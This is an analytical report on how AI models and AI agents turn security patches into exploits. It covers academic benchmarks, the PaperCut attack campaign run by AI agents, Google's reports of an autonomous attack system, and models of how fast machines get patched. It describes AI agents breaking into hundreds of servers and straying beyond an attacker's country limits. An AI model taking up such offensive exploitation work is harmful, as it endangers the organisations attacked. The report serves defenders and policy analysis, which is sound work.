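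The models also had help that an attacker might not get. Each Windows trial began with the right file already picked out of the update, and Microsoft publishes debug symbols, which many other vendors don't. The researchers also set up the Windows test machine to crash at once on any memory error, which makes a flaw easier to confirm.

Finally, Anthropic was testing its own models. It has a commercial interest in their looking capable, and it chose the software, flaws and scoring. Two tests designed by academics provide a check on its results.

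Lee and Brumley gave nine AI models the patch for each of 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome. They left V8's defences on, including a sandbox that keeps a fault in one part of V8's memory from spreading to the rest. Each model had three attempts per flaw, and software rather than another AI model checked each stage. The table gives the number of flaws on which each of four models reached or passed each stage.

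| Stage (41 flaws) | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the patched code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 16 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Got outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ran its own code** | **18** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

Mythos Preview fully exploited 44% of the flaws, the same share as in Anthropic's Firefox test and at a similar cost. Attempts averaged $204, so three attempts at each of the 41 flaws come to about $25,000, or $1,400 per exploited flaw.

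GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. None of the other seven models, all publicly available, escaped the sandbox in the main test. One of them, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, triggered 16 of the flaws but did not turn any of them into an exploit. Most of the public models did not run out of steps, so Lee and Brumley doubt that more steps would have helped much.

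The exact counts are not very stable. When Lee and Brumley added automatic hints, Mythos Preview's total fell from 18 to 16. The Decoder reported that the benchmark's public leaderboard lists 21 with hints. The gap between Mythos Preview and the rest is far bigger than these differences. Epoch AI, drawing partly on the same academic tests, also concludes that Mythos Preview was a big jump in AI's ability to exploit flaws.

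Wang and colleagues tested only the last step, turning a known flaw into an exploit. They gave agents 898 flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and a wide range of ordinary programs. Each flaw came with a description and a working proof of concept, but not the patch. With a two-hour limit and standard defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, exploited 54, and no other model exploited more than 15. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote the paper and helped run some of the experiments, but the academics designed them.

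Wang and colleagues then re-ran the successful attempts with the standard defences on. Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 exploits to 45, and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. In V8, Mythos Preview's total fell from 38 to 17 and GPT-5.5's from 27 to 3. This helps explain why GPT-5.5 looks close to Mythos Preview in Wang and colleagues' first run but far behind in Lee and Brumley's test, which kept the defences on throughout. In the Linux kernel, however, GPT-5.5 exploited more flaws than Mythos Preview with defences on, eight to three.

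The two-hour limit may also have been too short. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits near the end, while Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after about 30 minutes.

The newest models in these tests date from about the middle of 2026. The best AI at the end of the year can probably do at least as well, given how much Anthropic's public models improved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8.

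### Working without source code

Anthropic's Windows result is surprising because AI models had been poor at reading compiled patches not long before. *Empirical Study of Code Large Language Models for Binary Security Patch Detection* (Li, 2025) tested only whether models specialised in code could tell if a compiled patch fixed a security flaw. Without extra training, the models struggled even when given carefully written instructions.

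Dahan got better results from Akamai's automated tool, which splits the analysis among several AI agents. Dahan ran it on three monthly Windows releases in 2025, using OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, and checked a selection of its reports by hand. The tool found the right file 88.6% of the time and the right function 83.9% of the time, and it correctly explained the cause of the flaw 71.4% of the time. Most of its errors came from analyzing the wrong code. When it had the right code, it explained the flaw correctly in about 96% of cases.

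Those percentages are for explanations, not exploits. In one case, Dahan used the tool's report to crash Windows, which took a few hours. The AI did most of the reverse engineering, but it also led the work in a wrong direction, and an experienced researcher had to correct it.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Patch2Vuln*, made the task harder by withholding the advisory. They gave GPT-5.5 compiled software from before and after 20 security updates for Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The model found the relevant code in 10 of the 20 and named the right type of flaw in 11. It reported no security flaws in five other updates that fixed none.

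In seven of the ten misses, the model was not given the code it needed. In six of those, the conventional software that compares the two versions had missed the relevant function or ranked it too low, and in the seventh the model got too little of the surrounding code. Only the other three misses were the model's own errors. As with Akamai's tool, finding the right code among all the changes was harder than understanding it.

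None of the 20 updates led to a crash, while Anthropic got 18 crashes from 21 Windows patches, but the two teams set different tasks. David and Gervais asked the model to explain each flaw and let it choose only from a short list of safe tests. Anthropic's models were trying to crash the machine, could write and run any code, and had the advisory and the debug symbols. The Ubuntu result shows how often GPT-5.5 could locate a flaw with very little help. It leaves open whether the model could have caused crashes if David and Gervais had let it try freely.

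### How much of the success comes from the patch

Xiao and colleagues did not run the same models on the same software without the patches, so their study measures how fast a model can turn a patch into an exploit, but not how much time the patch saved. The saving may be large, but Mythos Preview had also helped Mozilla find flaws in Firefox without using a patch, and nobody knows how many of the study's 18 flaws it would have found the same way.

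The wording around a patch seems to matter less than the code. Pu and colleagues sorted the Linux fixes by how much the programmer's note revealed about the flaw. The agent crashed the kernel in 6 of 8 cases when the note explained how to trigger the flaw, in 44 of 79 when it mentioned a problem but not how to trigger it, and in 6 of 13 when it mentioned no problem that anyone could trigger. The first and last groups are too small for their exact percentages to be reliable, but an uninformative note clearly did not stop the agent.

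In tests by Wang and colleagues, agents often broke in through a flaw other than the one they had been given. Mythos Preview did this in 69 cases and GPT-5.5 in 90, not counted in their official totals. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the original. Sometimes it decided it couldn't exploit the original and searched the program for another. The models may have already known about some of these flaws, because the software was out of date. But a computer missing one patch is often missing others, so a real attacker may also have several flaws to choose from.

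## What attackers have been seen to do

Real attackers have now done much of what those tests measured. In August 2026 an attacker's AI agents compared the patched and unpatched versions of a common office program, and broke into an organisation less than four hours after starting work. In November Google described another group whose software made such comparisons continuously. In both cases it is unclear how much the patch helped the attackers. The average time from patch to first attack, the statistic people cite most often, is a poor guide to how much patches help attackers.

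### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that schools, libraries and offices use to track and charge for printing. On 27 August 2026 it published an advisory and emergency patches for two flaws that together let an outsider take over the server running the software. Four days later an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began using AI agents to work on the flaws. GreyNoise, which records attacks through a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed what happened next.

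| Time (UTC) | Since start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | 0 | Attacker opens an empty workspace and downloads the advisory and both versions of the software |
| 15:54 | 1 h 10 min | Agents compare the versions and work on exploits |
| 16:09 | 1 h 25 min | Agents have a list of 462 servers that may be vulnerable |
| **18:39** | **3 h 55 min** | **First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia** |
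| 21:00 | 6 h 15 min | Attacker has full control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | 17 h 45 min | Mass campaign begins, with 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds |
| 23:12 | 32 h 27 min | More than 223 servers broken into |
| 2 September, 15:45 | 49 h | Last recorded break-in |

By the end, the agents had broken into at least 440 servers in 48 countries, and GreyNoise identified 395 of the organisations that ran them. The United States had 98 of the servers and the United Kingdom had 59. Nearly half were in education, probably because PaperCut has many customers there. The attacker had given the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, but they still broke into nine servers in South Africa and five in Brazil, which were both on the list. GreyNoise does not know why.

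SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports that, according to GreyNoise, the agents handled nearly all the tasks on their own, with "a handful of perceived human interruptions". At 16:04 on the first afternoon, the agents stopped to ask for permission to continue. The attacker was experienced. GreyNoise had been watching the same machine since early July, when it was attacking network equipment and other products from several vendors. The agents ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, so the attacker did not need a restricted model.

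GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full domain control at only 12 organisations, or 3% of those it could name. Full domain control means control of the system that manages every account and computer on a network. The attacker gained it within seven minutes at one of the 12, an American high school.

GreyNoise credits ordinary defences with part of the low figure, and in at least one case a web firewall stopped the attack outright. But 12 is a minimum, because the attacker had not yet gone back to many of the other victims when GreyNoise last looked. By then, the agents had collected login details from 280 of the 440 servers. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access to someone else.

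### What the patch added

PaperCut issued emergency patches because other attackers were already exploiting both flaws. Those attackers did not learn about the flaws from the patches, so some attacks on PaperCut servers would have happened without them.

We also can't be sure that this attacker learned about the flaws by comparing versions. The agents began by searching the internet for published exploits. If they found anything useful, the comparison may have mattered less than its place in the timeline suggests. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that security researchers, some of them at Huntress, had used language models to build working exploits within a day of the advisory. So by 31 August, researchers had held working exploits for about three days, and attackers for longer.

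Still, the attacker seems to have started without one. A second security company, Blackpoint, found the campaign while responding to an attack on a PaperCut server, and traced it to a directory that the attacker had left open to the internet. According to Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, the earliest files are research notes from before the agents had tried an exploit on anyone. They show the agents collecting advisories, looking for public research, and then comparing patched and unpatched copies and noting the relevant changes. Most likely, the flaws were already dangerous, and the patch and its advisory helped one more attacker use them, on a far larger scale than anyone is known to have managed before.

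The agents were quick, but a slower attacker might still have found many unpatched servers. The patch came out on a Thursday and the first break-in followed on the Monday, so an administrator who worked ordinary hours had two working days to install it. If a human expert had needed two weeks to build the same exploit, some of the 440 servers would have been patched by then, but perhaps not most. The organisations in Verizon's report took a median of 43 days to patch, and PaperCut's customers may have been as slow.

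The agents' ability to do tedious work probably mattered more. Blackpoint concluded that AI's main effect was to reduce the human effort needed, and that the attack involved no new technique. A file from 1 September lists 291 failed attempts by cause. In 161 of them the attack seemed to run but did not produce the expected result, and in 60 the attacker's code ran on the server but could not complete the next step. The agents used such lists to change their software and try again. This is the work Graham described in 2008 when he objected that an exploit for one system often needs changes before it works on another. Doing it for several hundred servers would have taken a person a long time.

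The case therefore gives some support to Chauvin's view that attackers leave most vulnerabilities alone because they are short of labour. But this attacker also broke into hundreds of networks and then neglected most of them, which gives some support to Root Evidence's view that criminals already have more targets than they can use.

### Google's report of a system that reads every patch

The PaperCut agents worked on one product, chosen by a person. The 16 November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on how attackers use AI, described a more worrying system that watched for patches and attacked the flaws they revealed. Google's researchers found it on a server that its operators had left exposed. The system used several AI models, some running on the operators' own machines, to compare the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement.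 When it found a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and launched it without waiting for a person.

Google says that attackers built the system and also used it. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts now believe they have seen the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end. In the previous edition of its report, two months earlier, Google had described no fully autonomous attacks of this kind on real targets. The same server held stolen data that pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a country.

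Google did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had broken into (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The server also held programs for guessing passwords, so the stolen data alone does not show which victims the attackers reached through a patch and which through a weak password. The PaperCut case is much better documented, with times, victims and two separate investigations. Google's finding matters because it shows that somebody thought it worthwhile to automate the whole sequence and leave it running.

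Web applications are a sensible target because their source code is often public, and Tran and colleagues found that even cheap models could exploit many flaws in such code from the fix alone. Google suggests that attackers may get more from their models by pointing them at N-days, because a patch limits how much code a model has to study, while a hunt for an unknown flaw has no obvious end. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Matthews that attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and in greater numbers.

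These systems also fail often. They leave conspicuous traces that make them easier to detect, and some of their exploits do not work. After the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did nothing, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. But The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports an attack on PHP that month that reached a European government body and showed signs of AI agents at work.

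### Attackers who did not need a patch

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) points the other way. It reports the first time Google had found criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular web-based tool for administering computers, though an attacker would still have needed a valid password. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google told the vendor and may have stopped them in time. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them too.

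Google inferred that AI was involved from the style of the code, which contained long, textbook-style explanatory comments and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. This is decent evidence that AI wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, although Google has high confidence in both. If Google is right, this is a real example of what Holley and others assume when they argue for fast patching, which is that attackers with AI will find flaws whether or not anyone publishes a fix.

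The same edition also describes a North Korean group using AI on published flaws. The group sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse different CVE entries and check proofs of concept. Google thought the group could not practically have built up its stock of exploits without AI.

Attackers are using AI both ways, and it would help to know which is growing faster. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's annual count of zero-days as 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, which is no clear trend. The count jumped in 2026, when Otto reports that Google counted 22 in August alone, up from about 11 per month earlier in the year.

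But attacks on all kinds of vulnerability rose in 2026. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes the increase to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The study found 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*).

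Google's later zero-day figures make that explanation look doubtful. Eleven zero-days a month for seven months, plus 22 in August, come to about 99, or 70% of the 141. In 2025 the share was 71% (90 of 127). On these numbers, zero-days and N-days grew at about the same rate, and neither explains the rise by itself. The estimate is rough because it combines separate reports that may have counted differently. It probably also understates N-days, because by the end of August attackers had had little time to exploit flaws patched that summer.

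In September, Google's researchers wrote only that attackers might be finding it easier to have AI compare versions and patches than to discover new zero-days. The system Google described seven weeks later is the company's first public example of attackers using AI this way without human help.

### Why average time-to-exploit misleads

The usual statistics on how fast attackers exploit patches would barely reflect the PaperCut case. Both flaws count as zero-days, so their time-to-exploit is negative, and the AI agents' attacks on those 440 servers don't change it.

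The best-known figures on average time-to-exploit come from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. The average reportedly fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to below zero by 2024, and then to about minus seven days in 2025. An average below zero must include attacks that began before the patch, and those attacks can't be used to measure how long it takes to develop an exploit from a patch. The figures therefore don't establish that attackers now turn patches into exploits almost at once, though people often quote them as evidence of this.

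An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Attackers exploit four N-days and one zero-day in the earlier year, and four N-days and four zero-days in the later year. They exploit the N-days at exactly the same speed in both years.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| N-days: days from patch to first attack | 5, 15, 30, 50 | 5, 15, 30, 50 |
| Zero-days: days from patch to first attack | −40 | −40, −40, −40, −40 |
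| **Average for N-days only** | **25** | **25** |
| **Average for all** | **12** | **−7.5** |

Attackers who waited for the patch got no faster, yet the overall average fell by almost 20 days, to below zero. The median has the same problem, falling from 15 days to minus 17.5. A single outlier can also outweigh all the other cases in the average. If attackers had secretly used the earlier year's one zero-day for two years before its patch, that year's average would be minus 126 days.

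Even so, N-day attacks may well have become faster. Garrity found attacks starting sooner after publication in 2026 than in 2025, and Charrier and colleagues describe a shrinking gap between the disclosure of an N-day and its use by several groups. But a measure of how fast attackers work from patches should exclude zero-days.

Recent figures also leave out slow attacks, which have not happened yet. An analyst who looked at the later year's N-days 20 days after their patches came out would see only the attacks on days 5 and 15, and would report an average of 10 days. The true average, once the slower attacks had happened, would be 25. For this reason alone, the newest point on a graph of time-to-exploit will tend to look alarmingly low unless whoever draws the graph corrects for it.

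Measurements of the time to exploit also depend on which event they use as the end point. FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Time Drops from 125 Days to 12 Hours* reports on a study of 69,159 vulnerabilities by the firm Cogent Research. The study puts the time needed to develop an exploit at 125.3 days in January 2025 and half a day in April 2026, and credits AI with the change. Mandiant's average was already below zero in 2024, so the two series must measure different things. Mandiant's ends at the first known attack, while Cogent's, as FeedBagel describes it, ends when someone has a way to exploit the flaw, which may be months before any attack or may never lead to one. Comparing Mandiant's 2024 figure with Cogent's for January 2025 would therefore wrongly suggest that attackers had become four months slower.

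The choice of starting point can make an attack based on a patch look like a zero-day. Suppose Lantern's source code was public, and an attacker read the fix there on 9 March and attacked on 20 March, before the release on 28 March. The time-to-exploit would be minus eight days if counted from the release, as if the attacker had found the flaw alone, but 11 days if counted from 9 March, when outsiders could first read the fix. Tran and colleagues found that nearly all the fixes they could retrieve appeared in public code before the CVE entry, so this could happen to many open-source projects. Some negative values in time-to-exploit statistics may therefore come from patch diffing, though nobody has published a count.

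Most of the long fall in Mandiant's average came too early to be due to AI. The average had dropped below zero by 2024, and models that can turn compiled Windows patches into working exploits appeared only in 2026. Charrier and colleagues attribute part of the trend to espionage groups linked to China, which used to guard their exploits closely and now seem to share them, so that several groups attack soon after a flaw becomes public.

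Better detection also lowers measured time-to-exploit. If investigators get better at tracing attacks back to their beginning, they date the first known attack earlier, even if attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

An average that covered only N-days and started when outsiders could first read the fix would avoid most of these problems. If it fell sharply after capable models became available, that would be consistent with AI having made patch diffing faster, but it would not show how each attacker learned about the flaw. The PaperCut attacker looked for a published exploit and compared the two versions, both within 70 minutes of starting. If that had been the first known attack on those flaws, the recorded time would have been four days whether the attacker learned about them from an exploit or from the comparison.

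### How many vulnerabilities attackers use

All the counts show that attackers use very few of the vulnerabilities that become public, but the estimates differ by a factor of about six. VulnCheck put the share at 1.4% for the first half of 2026. Google's numbers imply a share of only 0.2–0.3%. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to a peak of 10,740 in August, so the eight months produced between about 50,000 and 86,000 vulnerabilities, assuming that no month fell below January's figure. Attackers exploited 141 of them. CISA's list implies about the same share as Google's numbers.

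The difference arises partly because the organisations include different vulnerabilities and accept different evidence of an attack. CISA's additions, for example, can include flaws that became public years ago.

A low or falling share of exploited vulnerabilities is only weak reassurance, because the number exploited can still be rising. If the number of published vulnerabilities doubles and the number exploited grows by half, the share falls by a quarter. Something like this may be happening now. The share VulnCheck reports has roughly halved since late 2023, but Google counted more exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025. AI is adding to the number of published vulnerabilities much faster than attackers can be adding to the number exploited.

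The share also does not reflect how many victims were attacked through each flaw. PaperCut's two flaws add two to the count of exploited vulnerabilities, as would two flaws that a spy agency used once each against a single embassy. The number of organisations that attackers reach through patched flaws would be more useful to know. It could rise steeply while the share of flaws they exploit stayed at 1%.

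There is some reason to expect the share itself to rise. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that flaws found by AI are more likely than others to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. About half of them do, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), and attackers prize such flaws. Yet Garrity found that by the end of June attackers had exploited AI-discovered flaws about as rarely as others, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). The article also reports a VulnCheck researcher's conclusion that AI was so far helping people who look for vulnerabilities more than people who exploit them. The PaperCut campaign came a month later, but the researcher may still be right about vulnerabilities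 in general, because one campaign, however large, barely changes the number of vulnerabilities exploited.

Many break-ins involve no exploit. IntelFusions' *Most French data thefts needed no exploit, CERT-FR finds* (2026) summarises a report by the French government's incident-response team, which learned of 196 thefts of data from web applications in 2025, up from 130 the year before. In most of the cases the team worked on, the thieves used someone's real login, tricked an employee, or found the data unprotected. Attackers who use AI agents often get in the same way. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reviews seven such incidents and finds that they had weak passwords and badly configured login systems in common. Faster patching would not have fixed the passwords, though in at least one of the seven incidents the attacker also exploited a known software flaw.

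## Whether faster patching leaves computers exposed for longer or shorter

Faster patching can change how long a computer stays open to attack through a flaw that the vendor has already fixed. That depends on how soon somebody has an exploit and how soon the computer's owner installs the patch. AI has sped up writing exploits far more than installing patches, so each patch probably now leaves owners who install it late exposed for longer than it used to. Fixing the flaw can still be the better choice if attackers would otherwise have found it themselves.

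### A way to measure exposure

For a single patch, exposure is the number of days that an average machine stays unpatched after an exploit exists. Let F(t) be the share of machines patched t days after the release, so that 1 − F(t) is the share still unpatched, and let t_e be the day on which the first exploit is ready. Then exposure is

E = ∫ from t_e to infinity of (1 − F(t)) dt

The integral adds up the share of machines that are unpatched each day. If 40% of machines lack the patch on one day and 30% on the next, those two days add 0.7 days to the average machine's exposure.

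Suppose the share of machines without the patch halves every h days, so half lack it after h days and a quarter after 2h days. The formula then becomes E = (h / ln 2) · 2^(−t_e/h), where ln 2 is about 0.693.

| Unpatched share halves every | Exploit on day 30 | Exploit after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.5 days | 9.6 days |
| 1 day | almost 0 | 1.0 days |

In the top row, the slow exploit arrives when 95% of machines have the patch. The fast one arrives when almost none do, so exposure is about 19 times as high. Installing patches seven times faster removes most of the increase. To bring exposure back to 0.5 days, the unpatched share would have to halve every 15 hours.

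Attackers would gain little by speeding up further. Even an exploit ready at the moment of release would raise the 9.6 days only to 10.1. Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in under an hour, so for patches that AI can exploit quickly, nearly all further change in exposure would have to come from how fast the patches are installed.

Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reached a similar view in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), which used simple mathematical models to compare several possible advances. In these models, automated exploit-writing helped attackers more than automated patch-writing helped defenders, but installing patches faster could matter more than either.

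E measures the opportunity for attacks, not the attacks themselves. Nobody ever uses an exploit for most patches, and an unpatched machine may be out of an attacker's reach. E also leaves out any use of the flaw before the release, unless the patch revealed the flaw. If Lantern's source code was public and somebody had an exploit on 10 March, a day after the fix appeared in the code, every machine would be exposed for the 18 days until the release on 28 March. The table would omit those days because its count starts at the release.

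### Writing the fix sooner, or holding it back

If a vendor writes and releases a fix a week sooner, anyone using the flaw as a zero-day has a week less to do so. The earlier release doesn't change E, because attackers start working from the patch, and users start installing it, only when it is released.

The benefit of releasing a fix a week sooner depends on whether attackers already know about the flaw. If there is a 5% chance that they are using Lantern's caption flaw, the earlier release reduces expected exposure by 0.35 days per machine (5% of seven), which is small next to the 9.6 days that may follow the release. If attackers are certainly using it, the earlier release spares every machine the full seven days, which is why vendors hurry out patches for flaws already under attack.

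Suppose Lantern's developers keep their code private and hold back a finished fix for two weeks. If nothing else changes, the same 9.6 days of exposure begin two weeks later, and any attackers who already know about the flaw have two more weeks to use it.

The delay can reduce exposure overall if the developers use it to speed up installation. They might let hospitals test the update confidentially, so that after the release the unpatched share halves every three days instead of every seven. E then falls from 9.6 days to 3.9. This reduction of nearly six days is larger than the exposure the delay adds, unless the chance that attackers are already using the flaw is above about 40%.

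### How quickly machines get their patches

The best data on installation come from Qualys, a security company that supplied more than a billion records to Verizon's report on data breaches. The records cover flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities and count each flaw on each machine separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of these instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% had no prospect of being closed soon.

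That last 9% matters because the halving example assumes that every machine eventually gets the patch. Suppose instead that 9% of machines never get it, and that the rest install it at a rate that leaves 35% of all machines unpatched on day 28. Over one year, the average machine is then exposed for about 35 days if the exploit arrives on day 30 and about 53 days if it arrives after 12 hours. The faster exploit increases exposure by about half, rather than multiplying it by 19 as in the halving example, because the machines that never get the patch are exposed for most of the year in both cases.

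Of those 53 days, 33 come from the 9% of machines that never get the patch. If all the others installed patches twice as fast, the average would fall to about 43 days. If the 9% became as fast as the others, it would fall to about 22. These numbers are rough, partly because Qualys counts from when CISA lists a flaw, and the patch may have come out earlier. But they suggest that an organisation may gain more by finding its forgotten machines than by speeding up patching on the well-run ones.

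Abbasi argues that organisations are working as hard as ever but now have more flaws to fix than they can keep up with. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days, while the number of instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The number still open at day 28 grew from 31 million to 184 million. The share still open fell from 45% to 35%, though it was higher in 2025 than in 2024. Some of the growth in instances may also come from Qualys monitoring more machines. Abbasi recommends automated patching, which Qualys sells.

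The nine-day figure is probably lower than Verizon's median of 43 days because the two measure different things. If a company patches 450 of its 500 computers in the first week and the last 50 in week six, Qualys records 450 quick closures, while Verizon counts the flaw as patched only in week six. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, the median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 flaws from CISA's list to patch, up from 11 the year before. Patching also got slower that year, which is consistent with a heavier load slowing installation. However, the data cover only two years and end in October 2025, before AI multiplied the number of patches.

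Some of the delay is deliberate. Windows Autopatch sends an update to a few computers first, so that a faulty update breaks few of them. Microsoft's *Windows Autopatch groups policies* gives the default settings for computers that can't restart at just any time. Test machines get the update at once, and four further groups get it after one, five, nine and ten days. Users outside the test group then have two to five days before a deadline. A computer in the group that waits nine days may therefore go without the patch until day 14, even when everything works as intended. If somebody has an exploit after 12 hours, that computer would be exposed for 13.5 days.

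Restarts cause more delay. Organisations typically wait three to five days after installing a Windows update before forcing a restart, according to *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (Tulip, 2026). A hotpatch changes the running code in memory, so the fix takes effect without a restart. Microsoft reports that, with hotpatching, 81% of its own enrolled computers were patched within 24 hours, 90% within five days and 95% in under three weeks. Reaching 95% had previously taken up to nine months.

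On those figures, an exploit ready after 12 hours would leave the average enrolled machine exposed for about two days in the first three weeks. If the unpatched share instead halved every seven days, the average exposure would be about eight days. Patching also slowed towards the end. The unpatched share halved about every ten hours over the first day, but going from 10% unpatched to 5% may have taken another two weeks.

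The vendor measured these figures on its own staff's computers, and other organisations may do less well. But Tulip reports that four companies with 30,000 to 70,000 devices each reached 90% in half their previous time, without changing their update policies. Since May 2026, Autopatch has used hotpatches by default on computers that meet the requirements, although some updates still need a restart. One of the first replies to the announcement of this change came from an administrator who had barely tested hotpatching and asked how to keep it off.

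### What more patches do to exposure

If every patch brings its own E, fixing ten times as many flaws brings ten times as much exposure, including to flaws that attackers might never have found. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 flaws that Microsoft disclosed in its own products by the end of November, 4.7 times the 2025 total.

Multiplying by the number of patches overstates the problem for Windows, because the fixes arrive together in one cumulative update and a machine without it lacks all of them for the same days. Suppose, for illustration, that each fix has an independent 1% chance of leading to an exploit within 12 hours, and that the share of machines without the update halves every seven days. With 100 fixes in a release, the chance of at least one such exploit is 63%, and the expected time during which at least one works is an average of 6.1 days per machine.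 With 1,093 fixes, an exploit is practically certain and the average rises to 9.6 days. A roughly eleven-fold increase in fixes therefore lengthens the time a machine is open to attack by less than 60%.

The extra exploits still matter because an attacker who has several can combine them, or use one where a defence blocks another. But installing a cumulative update takes one download and at most one restart whether it contains a hundred fixes or a thousand, so there is little reason to expect larger Windows releases to slow installation much, unless they break things more often.

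KBY Technologies also found that the number of Microsoft flaws marked as exploited had not risen, with 21 so far in 2026 against 23 in 2025. But Microsoft assesses exploitation as of the day an advisory first appears, so the marks mostly identify flaws that attackers were using before the patch. They don't show whether attackers later used the patches to help exploit the other 5,500 or so flaws.

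Open-source software is different because thousands of separate projects, many run by volunteers, have to fix their own flaws. Since 7 April 2026, Anthropic has run Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and researchers access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects with its own models and publishes a running count of the results (Anthropic, 2026).

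| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| **Patched** | **629** |

Projects had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. At the pace of Glasswing's first seven months, patching the rest would take about four more years, though some of those reports are probably false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check. Anthropic also warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

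The open-source part of Glasswing has added few patches for attackers to read. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published so far in 2026. Attackers had exploited two of the 442. VulnCheck sees this as a sign that the project was oversold. But Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's count leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, so nobody outside those companies can tell how much of this year's growth in patches comes from Glasswing.

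The growing number of flaws being found seems to be slowing down the people who fix them. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches, according to an article reposted on longform.social. In *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, Cimpanu (2026) warned that developers were spending so much time sorting through AI-written reports that patches might be delayed.

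Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the bottleneck at the company too, and offers projects a free scanner that sends them its findings directly. This can move the checking to the maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the scanner's 34 published reports, by VulnCheck's count. They confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and had yet to assess the other nine.

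AI that writes patches can shorten exposure only up to a point, because a maintainer still has to decide whether the flaw is real and whether the patch is safe to ship. Anthropic already includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can. Until a patch is released, attackers can't study it to find the flaw, but someone else may find the flaw independently.

### Whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway

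Eric Rescorla asked in 2005 whether looking for vulnerabilities was worth the trouble. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla reasoned that publishing a flaw exposes everyone who is slow to patch, whereas leaving it undiscovered exposes people only if attackers find it. Looking for flaws is therefore worthwhile if attackers would probably have found the same ones, or if a program has few enough flaws that removing some leaves noticeably fewer to find. Rescorla saw no strong evidence in the data that programs were running out of flaws. (Rescorla later became chief technology officer of Firefox, the post now held by Holley, who thinks that defenders can find them all.)

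The exposure formula gives a rough estimate of how likely attackers must be to find a flaw for fixing it to be worthwhile. Suppose that if nobody fixes Lantern's flaw and attackers find it, they use it for 60 days before anyone notices. The average machine is then exposed for another 10.1 days after the patch comes out, because the exploit already exists, for a total of about 70 days. If the developers instead fix the flaw now, and attackers build an exploit from the patch within 12 hours, the average machine is exposed for 9.6 days.

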